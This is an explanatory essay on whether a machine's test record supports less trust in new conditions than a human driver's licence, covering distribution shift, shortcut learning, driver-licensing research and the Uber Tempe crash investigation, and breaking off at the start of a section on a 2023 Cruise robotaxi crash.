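# Does a machine's test record say less about new conditions than a licensed human's?

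## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Most people accept without much thought that a short test can license someone for years of unsupervised work. A learner drives with an examiner for part of an hour and may then drive for decades, including through snow, floods and unfamiliar cities that the test didn't cover. A medical student answers a long list of exam questions and then treats patients whose cases match none of them.

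Machines have begun to take similar tests. Hyundai and Motional, a company that develops driverless technology, put an Ioniq 5 robotaxi through a simulated licence exam in Las Vegas, and InsideEVs' *Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Passes Simulated Driving Test In Las Vegas* reports that it passed without a mistake. The car drove on a closed course with other traffic and did not earn a valid licence. An accredited examiner sat in the passenger seat and, according to *Watch driverless Hyundai take American driving test*, judged the car by the criteria she uses for people. A person who drove that well in an official test could then drive on any public road in the country. Many people would not trust the car's automated driving system (software that does all the driving within set limits, with no human driver supervising) that widely on the same evidence, and they have an argument for their view.

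### The argument, step by step

1. A test samples few of the conditions in which its taker will later work.
2. Anyone who trusts the result beyond those conditions needs a further assumption about how performance carries over.
3. For people, shared perception, common sense and long experience of other people supply that assumption.
4. For a machine, nothing comparable supplies it.
5. So the same score supports less trust in the machine, outside the tested conditions, than it does in the person.

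Steps 1 and 2 hold for anything that takes a test. They also hold for a record, meaning what happened in actual use rather than in an exam, because a record covers only the conditions that have come up so far. The dispute is over steps 3 and 4. The conclusion is about evidence, so it would hold even if the machine were safer than the human.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to explain the reasoning behind those two steps. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that would be useful for many other things. A chess program's skill comes largely from the intelligence of the people who wrote it, so "the same assumption does not apply". Psychologists have a related condition, measurement invariance, which holds when a test measures the same thing in two different groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human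 Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats this condition as necessary for any valid comparison of scores between people and language models, and shows that a personality test does not meet it.

However, Chollet's inference is too weak for a licensing authority, because it concerns only the capacity to learn. A driver who hits black ice for the first time has to cope at once, and the ability to learn to handle ice over a winter doesn't ensure that.

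### Proof of being sixteen

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to what the authority needs. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), he examines what each part of the American driving test would establish about a self-driving car. The written test covers the rules of the road, but a driver also has to know when to break one, for instance by crossing a double yellow line to get round a broken-down truck. The eye test checks that a person has the right glasses, but a car must also identify the objects it detects and predict what they may do next. The road test covers parking and turn signals but not spins, burst tyres or failed brakes.

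The candidate also shows a birth certificate, which people rarely think of as part of the test. It proves that the candidate is a human being of at least sixteen. Koopman treats that age as a proxy for several abilities the examiner never checks: handling ambiguity, growing more cautious when a situation turns unpredictable, understanding consequences, and finding something reasonable to do when something wholly unexpected happens. Driving skill alone is not enough for a licence, since a twelve-year-old who drove flawlessly would still be refused one.

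In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) explain that the proxy is acceptable for human drivers because society relies on "significant experience with human abilities and cognitive development", backed by compulsory insurance. They find no counterpart for a machine trusted on testing alone. They propose other grounds for trusting driverless cars enough to deploy them: rigorous engineering, close monitoring after deployment and a strong safety culture. Step 4 is therefore best read as the narrow claim that a machine's test score doesn't by itself provide what age and shared humanity provide for a person, though something else may well do so.

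Koopman gives little evidence for the human side of his argument. He writes that people do remarkably well when something unexpected happens and that machine learning is notoriously bad at detecting unfamiliar situations, but he offers no data for either claim. Whether a licence predicts how its holder will drive is also an empirical question.

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, the best-known advocate of a driving test for machines, doesn't rely on the test alone. He told Fortune (2024) that it would keep poor robot drivers off the road much as the human test keeps out incompetent people, but that no test could prevent every crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme his group has since developed, which has two halves. The first resembles a licence exam, with set scenarios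 such as a car cutting in. The second is meant to find dangers that nobody wrote into a scenario. It places the software in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters are far more frequent than in real life, then corrects the crash count for that excess so that the estimated rate stays unbiased. But the simulation draws on driving recorded within the car's operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and times for which its makers intend it), so it can recombine the known behaviour of road users but is much less useful for events missing from the recordings.

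### Doing worse and knowing less

People who make the argument often fail to separate the claim that machines do worse than people in new conditions from the claim that we know less about how machines will do there. Either claim can be true without the other.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds 62.5% of the time on average. The first fails more as the road gets more winding, and the second as the fog thickens. No simple rule describes when the last two fail, if there is a pattern at all. The owner of the first car can therefore avoid winding roads, while the owner of the last can't tell which trips to avoid. Conversely, a car that always fails in snow does worse than a human driver, but its failures are predictable, so its maker can keep it out of snow.

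The argument's conclusion depends only on the claim about knowledge. Evidence that machines' performance collapses under new conditions supports it, because past collapses are a reason for doubt, but a machine doing well by luck would not remove that doubt.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers a serious reply to step 4 on knowledge. The study rated tasks by the demands they make, drew up an ability profile for each of 15 large language models, and compared the two to predict success on individual questions. Across 63 tasks, the method beat predictors that lacked the demand ratings, and its advantage was clearest on new tasks and new benchmarks. So it is too strong to claim that nothing lets us carry a machine's results over to new work. But the prediction comes from the profile, and a bare score is a much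 poorer guide. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, says that ordinary benchmarks do not reliably predict outcomes on new tasks. The method also needs a task that somebody can rate in advance, so it suits exam questions better than unforeseen hazards on the road.

### How conditions change

For machines, "new conditions" means distribution shift. Each training example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the right answer y, such as "pedestrian". The examples follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which fixes how often each input occurs together with each answer. In use, inputs and right answers follow a distribution Q(x, y), and distribution shift means that Q differs from P. The usual test can't detect this difference, because engineers randomly split one collection of data into a training part and a test part, so both parts follow P.

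Sometimes the distribution of inputs changes, so P(x) differs from Q(x), but the right answer for any given input stays the same, so P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Statisticians call this covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

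In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, so P(y) differs from Q(y), but each outcome looks the same as before, so P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Disease is the standard example. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that its prevalence can vary drastically from one hospital to the next. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones (the figures are invented). If half the patients are sick, 90% of the flags are correct. If only 5% are sick, about a third of the flags are correct, even though neither the model nor how the disease presents has changed.

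The meaning of the same input can also change, so that P(y | x) differs from Q(y | x), which is called concept shift. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* gives the example of certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays, which might have been labeled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards.

The distinctions matter in practice because different kinds of change need different remedies. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), corrections that work for a new scanner fail when the prevalence of the disease has changed. The distinctions also matter when comparing machines with people, because human drivers expect nightfall, but anyone can be misled when the same evidence comes to mean something different. At the very start of 2020, for example, a radiologist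 had no more basis than a computer for interpreting those patches as COVID-19.

Engineers call a single input unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input. The term has no exact human counterpart, because nobody can list everything a person has learned from. An out-of-distribution input can still fall within the conditions the machine was built for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe, whose design domain excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. The car may misread the rare sign too. That sign is an edge case, a situation scarce or missing in training and testing because it seldom happens.

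### Shortcuts

A machine with an excellent test score can fail after a change that a person would hardly notice. The leading explanation is that the machine relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the shapes are moved, because it has learned to use position and ignore shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so a test with the same layout could not show which one the network had learned. Larger systems take similar shortcuts.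 Networks have recognised cows by the grass around them, and one pneumonia detector identified a hospital by its metal marker on the X-ray and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states the idea formally for robots that act on verbal instructions. Let T be the instructed task, U the visual information needed to carry it out, and Z an irrelevant cue in the scene. The intended robot chooses its action from U and T, while the shortcut robot chooses from U and Z. As long as each task always comes with its own cue, the two robots behave identically and get the same score. To tell them apart, the experimenters give the instruction for one task alongside the cue for another and count how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue.

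A machine's test score can't be interpreted in the same way as a person's. Geirhos and colleagues describe a "same strategy assumption", the habit of inferring from human-like performance that the method must be human-like too. This inference is often sound when comparing two people, but it needs checking when comparing a person with a network. One way to check is to measure whether the two make mistakes on the same inputs.

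People take shortcuts too. The same paper describes a student who memorizes a history book and does very well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding much. This is a reason to doubt that step 3 is obvious for professions that use multiple-choice exams. Newer machines also still take shortcuts. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chi and colleagues in which models that take both pictures and text answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagram removed.

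### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Human drivers who pass a certain test are known, from long experience, to fail 1% of the time in some unusual condition, say a road under a thin sheet of water. A machine has the same test score. It has learned either a sound rule, in which case it fails 0.1% of the time on the wet road, or a shortcut, in which case it fails 10% of the time. The score fits both, and we give them equal odds. The expected failure rate is then

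0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%,

about five times the human figure. The machine may well be ten times better than a person, but nobody can yet tell.

If the machine has the sound rule, the probability that it drives the wet road fifty times without failing is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If it has the shortcut, the probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. After fifty clean runs, then, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that it has the shortcut from one half to about 0.54%, and its expected failure rate falls to about 0.15%, well below the human rate of 1%. Twenty-three clean runs are enough to bring the expected rate under 1%. A failure on the first run would be just as informative, because it would make the shortcut about 99% likely.

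The result here depends heavily on the equal odds. If we had good reason to put the chance of the bad machine below one in eleven, the machine would be the better bet even before its first run. We can't get that chance from the argument in steps, which shows why ignorance can count against a machine but not how much ignorance there is.

Averages also hide the effect of a whole fleet sharing one rule. In an interview with Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman says that human drivers each react differently, while "computer drivers all react the same way". If a thousand human drivers meet the wet road on one evening, about ten fail, but for a thousand copies of the machine the expected number is about one or about a hundred, depending on which rule they share.

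Fifty runs closed the gap because somebody had thought of water on the road. Testers can't stage a condition that nobody has thought of, and accumulated mileage is a poor substitute for a staged test. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. If a hazard strikes at random, on average once in 100 million miles, it has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the tests. One such hazard hardly matters, but a thousand different ones would together strike about once every 100,000 miles. Human drivers haven't rehearsed for most of these hazards either, so here the argument depends on the assumption in step 3.

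To bear on the argument, then, a real failure has to survive three questions.

Was the condition new? A machine that fails in ordinary traffic is simply not good enough at its job, and more ordinary testing should expose it. This may be a common case: Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. (That is a share of crashes, and since most miles are ordinary miles, the rate per mile could still be far higher in strange conditions.)

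Would a competent person have managed? If not, the failure reveals no gap between the machine's test result and the person's.

And could anyone have foreseen the failure? If so, the condition had a name, and the developer could have run the fifty trials.

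## What a driving licence says about the person who holds it

Step 3 of the argument is that a person's performance carries over from tested conditions to untested ones. Driving is a good case for checking this, because licensing authorities keep both test results and crash records, and researchers in several countries have compared the two.

### What the examiner sees

Most licence tests cover eyesight, the rules of the road and the physical skill of handling a car, according to Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan, whose work Degroat describes in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (2015). The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) shows how licence exam rules vary across the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Thirty-eight of these jurisdictions hold the driving test on open roads, while Rhode Island and Virginia use closed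 roads. Fourteen states offer the exam only at fixed hours, usually business hours, and three others only in daylight.

The states require skills in five groups: knowing the car's controls, sitting and looking properly, manoeuvring, obeying signs and signals, and dealing with other road users. The skids and burst tyres that Koopman found missing have no group of their own, and neither does snow. A candidate who takes the test in Alaska in January may meet ice, but only because of the date.

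### Whether a better result means fewer crashes

If a driving test predicts anything, a person who takes it twice within a few days should usually get the same result. *Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton, 2001) reports a trial in which 366 British learners did this with the practical test. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result. Only 64% of the learners got the same result both times, compared with the roughly 52% expected by chance given the trial's pass rates. Of the 137 people who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

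Baughan and Sexton attribute most of the inconsistency in test results to learners who are only just good enough to pass on their best day. The examiners were probably not the cause, since two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. In Baughan and Sexton's simplified model, a learner makes serious errors at random, on average λ per test, and a single one means failure, so the chance of passing is e^(−λ). A learner who averages one serious error per test passes 37% of the time. If she never improves, her chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.632³, or about 75%. Her licence would prove that she once completed the test without a serious error.

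Baughan and Sexton still think the test is useful, because its main purpose is to make people practise. Britain didn't require a set amount of training, so the prospect of failing had to motivate learners. People who practise for a test presumably learn much that it doesn't cover. A developer who tunes software until it passes a fixed set of scenarios may gain much less, since the software may have learned only a shortcut.

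To see whether test faults predict crashes, the two researchers matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with their answers to a questionnaire about their first six months on the road. Among men, the number of minor faults had no relation to the number of accidents, and among women the relation was weak. But people with many faults also drove fewer miles and went out less after dark. The researchers therefore fitted the formula

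accidents = miles^b₁ × exp(b₂/age + b₃ × night driving + b₄ × faults),

in which the last term compares people of the same age who drive equally far and equally often in the dark. That term was statistically significant, so the people with more faults do seem to have been worse drivers who made up for it by driving less. In the language of automated driving, they had set themselves a narrower operational design domain. Baughan and Sexton warn that nobody understands this restraint and that a driver can abandon it at any time. They gave their later paper, *Do driving test errors predict accidents?* (2002), the subtitle "yes and no".

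Studies that count failed attempts find a clearer link. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. Each failed attempt was associated with 11% more police-reported crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more in the first year, after adjustment for age, neighbourhood income and education, and time spent with a learner's permit. The score on the passing test mattered less. Each penalty point was associated with about 1% more crashes in the first two months and under 0.5% more over the year. A candidate can pass with up to 25 points, so drivers who barely passed could have around a quarter more crashes in the first two months than those with perfect scores, though rounding in the published figures makes this estimate very approximate.

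*Attempts at the Practical On-Road Driving Test and the Hazard Perception Test* (2011) covered 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had a 79% higher risk of crashing than those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 20% to 165%). The hazard perception test measures how well a candidate spots developing dangers, and drivers who had failed it at least twice had an 83% higher risk. Most people don't fail that often, so these figures are weak evidence about the ordinary licence holder.

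Some parts of the exam are more informative than others. Maycock and Forsyth (1997), in *Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers. Part 4*, followed about 29,500 British drivers for three years and found that errors of awareness and anticipation in particular were associated with later accidents. The National Academies tested hazard training on 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State and also examined the road test, which had "limited predictive value" for identifying high-risk drivers. A score 10% better on questions about rear-end collisions was associated with a 20% lower chance of falling into the high-risk class. The outcome was a risk class, not a count of crashes. Gotkine (2023), in *Driving Skills at Licensure Can Predict Crashes Early in Licensure*, reports that among 16,914 young Ohio drivers who took a purpose-built simulator test, the best-performing class had a crash risk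 only 10% below average.

### The first months alone

Losing the adult in the passenger seat makes a far bigger difference than any of these scores. Medical Xpress' *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018) describes research led by the US National Institutes of Health. Teenagers were eight times more likely to have a collision or near miss in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months with a learner's permit. They were also four times more likely to brake suddenly, accelerate hard or take other risks. With the permit, they had crashes and near misses about as often as adults.

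A road test also takes place with an adult in the car, so the examiner sees teenagers in roughly the conditions in which they drive like adults. The licence then lets them drive unsupervised. This is a distribution shift, and their performance drops sharply across it. Some of the drop may come from harder roads and later hours, but the licence permits those too. If step 3 means that a pass carries over smoothly to unsupervised driving, it is false for teenagers.

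Still, even in the Ohio age group with the highest crash rate, at least 959 in every 1,000 new drivers got through their first two months without a police-reported crash. New drivers also improve quickly. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003), in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months*, found that crash rates fall most steeply in the first six months, and that crashes at night and crashes where the car runs off the road decline faster than others. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2011), several studies around the world show that crash rates drop sharply over the first 6 to 18 months, whatever age people start driving. The foundation adds that what drivers learn in that time "remains largely unknown".

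Age might explain part of the pattern, so it helps to compare people who start at different ages. These are the Ohio figures from Walshe and colleagues, as crashes per 1,000 licensed drivers:

| Age at licensing | First 2 months | First 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 27.2 | 130.5 |

The rates peak at 18 instead of falling steadily from 16 onwards, as they would if maturity were decisive. Ohio requires applicants under 18, but not older ones, to hold a permit for six months, take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional driving lessons, and practise for 50 hours, 10 of them at night. Preparation is therefore a plausible explanation, but the study had no mileage figures, and the youngest drivers also face limits on when they may drive.

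In *Crash rates over time among younger and older drivers*, Simons-Morton, Gershon and colleagues (2020) used data from instruments in the cars of 854 American volunteers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crashed 1.69 times as often per mile as those aged 18 to 20 and four times as often as those aged 35 to 55. But the oldest group had been driving for 28 years and the youngest for little more than one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of experience.

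The same study found no significant decline in the youngest group's crash rate over two years, but many of these teenagers had probably passed the steep early fall before they joined. They had already been driving for 1.3 years on average, including supervised practice. By the last three months, only 31 of the original 254 were still contributing data, and they had one crash between them. Simons-Morton and colleagues also describe a New Jersey study that followed people from the month they got their licences. Crash rates fell for about six months among those who started at 17, 18, 19 or 20, and fell most steeply for the youngest, who also had the highest rate in the first month.

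Age and experience both seem to matter, and probably more than the road test score. This evidence does not test Koopman's view that a driver's age is a proxy for judgement, because there are no licensed children to compare with older drivers.

### Graduated licences

Lawmakers have responded to the dangerous first months by making new drivers wait longer for a full licence. Under graduated licensing, a learner first drives with supervision, then alone with restrictions such as a ban on late-night driving or a limit on teenage passengers, and later without those restrictions. The first American programme began in 1996.

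In *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022) reviewed evaluations of graduated licensing and judged it effective. Across five studies, injury crashes per head of population fell by 2% to 46%, with a median of 21%. Stricter laws seem to work better. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower in American states with laws rated good than in states with laws rated poor.

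The results for slightly older teenagers are less encouraging. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* summarises a national study in which graduated licensing was associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds. MDedge, a medical news service, reports an estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18 since 1996, so the increase at 18 offsets most of the reduction at 16.

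Nobody knows why. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that some experts suspect teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the restrictions and then start with less preparation. The Ohio figures would fit that explanation. Another possibility is that people whom the law barred from driving at night at 16 have to learn it at 18. In that case, practice in easy conditions prepared them for hard ones less well than the scheme's designers had hoped.

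Graduated licensing reduces crashes at least partly by limiting exposure to danger, so the reduction doesn't prove that anyone has learned to drive better. *Learning to Drive Safely* lists "substantial evidence" for graduated licensing, but notes that many evaluations of driver education found no safety benefit. Walshe and colleagues cite a trial in DeKalb, Georgia, published in 1983. A later reanalysis found that training reduced crashes by 13.1% over six months, but the benefit didn't last to the one- and two-year follow-ups. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* sets out the plan for a new randomised trial in Pennsylvania, which will compare professional lessons, online hazard training and an unrelated safety course among 999 learners.

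### Experienced drivers somewhere new

The argument relies less on novices than on experienced drivers who cope with unfamiliar conditions, such as a British visitor driving on the right in Boston or a Texan driving through a first snowfall after moving north. The studies above don't show how well such drivers do, because they mostly compare drivers by age, test performance and time since licensing. None of them separates a driver's first encounter with snow from the fiftieth.

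They also don't separate out crashes in which a driver looked towards a motorcycle, failed to see it and pulled out. These crashes bear directly on step 3, where shared perception is a reason for trust. If people share a weakness in perception, a second driver may well miss what the first one missed.

Night crashes fall faster than other crashes as new drivers gain practice, which is at most weak evidence that a daytime exam leaves them poorly prepared for the dark. A driver with twenty years' experience might struggle less with a new condition, having perhaps learned caution that works in many places, but a licence doesn't certify that experience.

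### Familiar failures

A defender of the argument can accept all this and still say that people's failures are foreseeable. Before a 17-year-old takes the test, the authorities know that her risk will peak when she starts driving alone and will probably fall within months. Legislators used such knowledge when they wrote the night and passenger restrictions. Individual forecasts are possible too. West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, followed 809 young learners into their first year after the test and found that instructors' ratings of their pupils' accident risk helped to predict who had accidents. TRL, the British transport laboratory that published the report, suggests that instructors might identify high-risk pupils early enough to help them.

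This is a good reply, and it preserves much of the argument's conclusion. A weak test can be enough when it adds a little information to the great deal we already know about drivers. But the reply also changes the reason for trusting people. Most of what we know here comes from counting earlier drivers' crashes, and hardly any of it comes from understanding the human mind. Researchers can plot how novices improve without being able to say what they learn.

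A machine could in principle have the same kind of crash record, but at first it lacks a long line of predecessors known to resemble it. This year's 17-year-olds are much like last year's, while a new version of driving software may differ from the old one in ways that matter on the road. Every car running the same version adds to the same record, though, so a large fleet can build one quickly for the conditions it drives in.

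### Licences for machines

Sivak and Schoettle proposed in 2015 that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a licensing test too. They argued that the usual reason for graduated licences, that a teenager's experience in easy conditions is supposed to help in harder ones, doesn't apply to machines. In Sivak's view, a vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't. They did see a use for a provisional licence. If a manufacturer trusted its vehicle everywhere except at night and in snow, the vehicle could take a test for the remaining conditions and get a licence that excluded those two. After an upgrade, it could try for a full licence.

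Sivak's all-or-nothing view fits a missing sensor better than it fits software that learns from examples, which may handle snow well on some roads and badly on others. People and machines also differ less than he suggests if the rise in deaths at 18 does reflect a lack of practice in hard conditions. The case for a provisional licence doesn't depend on that difference, though. The licence would show that a vehicle had passed in the permitted conditions, and software can keep to those limits more reliably than a teenager can.

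A licence limited to certain conditions would protect less well against hazards that arise within those conditions. Sivak and Schoettle mentioned flooded roads and fallen power lines as things that sensing systems might fail to recognise. Either could appear on a warm afternoon, and the licence would show that the system could handle it only if the examiners had included it in the test.

Nine years later there was still no such federal licence. When Krisher wrote *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans* (2024), American companies certified their own vehicles, only a few states had rules specific to self-driving, and the federal guidelines were voluntary and included no driving test. Henry Liu was asking the federal government to create such a test. His examples of tasks included turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and noticing and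 giving way to a small pedestrian. His group has since developed the idea into the two-part assessment published in 2026.

Liu expected any company ready for large-scale deployment to find a basic test easy, so such a test could hardly distinguish among the systems that pass. The human road test has the same weakness, but authorities also have decades of crash statistics about similar drivers. If a vehicle passed Liu's basic test, they would have little other evidence about it until it had built up a record.

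*Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*, a Scientific American essay by a developer of autonomous shuttles, proposes a tougher exam modelled on drug trials. Human drivers and driving software would face the same scenarios many times, including vehicles coming the wrong way and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. Software that did at least as well as the people could go on the road. The author wants stricter tests for machines than for people because nobody can count on a machine to have instinct, reflexes or a sense of self-preservation.

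Passing the trials would not show that a machine can handle hazards nobody foresaw. But the trials would also measure how ordinary licensed drivers handle a wrong-way car or a police officer giving contradictory directions, which their road tests never did.

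## Two crashes in which software misread a pedestrian: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Crash investigations are another way to compare driving software with human drivers, because an automated car records most of what its sensors detect and how its software responds. Two crashes are especially well documented. In both, the sensors detected a pedestrian well before the car hit her, but the software then misinterpreted the sensor data.

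Driving software works in stages. Perception identifies and locates objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning sets the car's path and speed. A human supervisor, in the car or remote, is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Investigators found no broken sensor or failed part in either crash. Engineers call this kind of hazard a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as designed but can't handle the situation.

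### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a modified Volvo XC90 at night in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car was on its second lap of a fixed route, travelling at about 45 mph, when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car struck and killed the woman, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed her last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

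Uber's software classed every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Each class except "other" suggested a goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, this was normally to continue along that lane. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions). NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using this history whenever the class changed. If the new class was "other", the software had no goal to use either, so it treated the object as stationary.

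The car's data show how the software applied these rules to Herzberg. Radar detected her first, and the later entries come from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
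| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, which left it with a single position and no way to calculate her speed. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assigned her the goal of a car or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the road she was crossing.

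Her positions alone would have been enough to predict the collision. At 5.6 seconds before impact she was about 10 feet from the median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the lane next to the car's. That lane begins about 20 feet from the median, according to the NTSB's measurements, so she was walking at about 6 feet per second. The car's lane began 13.6 feet further on. At that pace she would enter it about 1.6 seconds before impact and still be in it when the car arrived. This rough calculation assumes that she kept walking straight ahead, but the car's data do put her partly in its lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

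Correctly classifying her as a pedestrian would not necessarily have saved her. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross by extending their observed movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Its classification of her kept changing, which repeatedly erased the tracking history that this prediction depended on.

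The software also lost time planning its response. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

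The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Under Uber's rules, the car would then brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained when the delay began.

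The Volvo's built-in emergency braking, a simpler system than Uber's, would probably have done better. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

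### The woman in the driver's seat

The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact, while a television programme streamed on her phone. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was adequate. A police officer who later drove slowly towards a stand-in in similar clothes could see her from 637 feet away, though the officer knew where to look.

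The operator seemed well qualified. She had a valid licence, had completed a three-week training programme with written and driving tests, and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. But her job was to watch a machine drive, which a driving test doesn't assess. The NTSB says people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and cites research showing that they miss more failures when a system rarely fails. This counts against step 3 of the argument, because her ability as a driver carried over badly to a closely related task.

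She was also breaking a rule against using phones, which makes her case less typical, though perhaps not by much. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the same rule in under a year, even though it seldom checked the videos. It had also cut each car's crew from two to one about five months before the crash. Other companies, including Cruise, used two-person crews (Fortune, 2019).

### Was Tempe a new condition?

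The conditions of the Tempe crash were hardly new to Uber's cars. They had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle, which may have been rare in the training data. If so, she was an edge case for the part of the software that classified objects. But the rule that discarded her tracking history applied to any object whose class changed.

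Going by the NTSB's estimate of the time available, a competent driver would probably have reacted soon enough. Uber had foreseen the hazard, and its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers. Yet the software's list of goals for such pedestrians left out their most likely movement, crossing the road.

The Tempe crash is therefore useful evidence of how little a test record can reveal, but poor evidence that machines collapse when conditions change. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and no Uber car hit a pedestrian in any of them. But operators were there to step in when the software went wrong, so the record reflected the software and its operators together, and could look good as long as the operators were paying attention.

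### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran a paid robotaxi service in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. It published the two reports together (Cruise, 2024).

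Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and the published version of its report has many redactions. Stanford CIS (2024) adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's findings in Cruise's favour therefore need more caution than its findings against Cruise.

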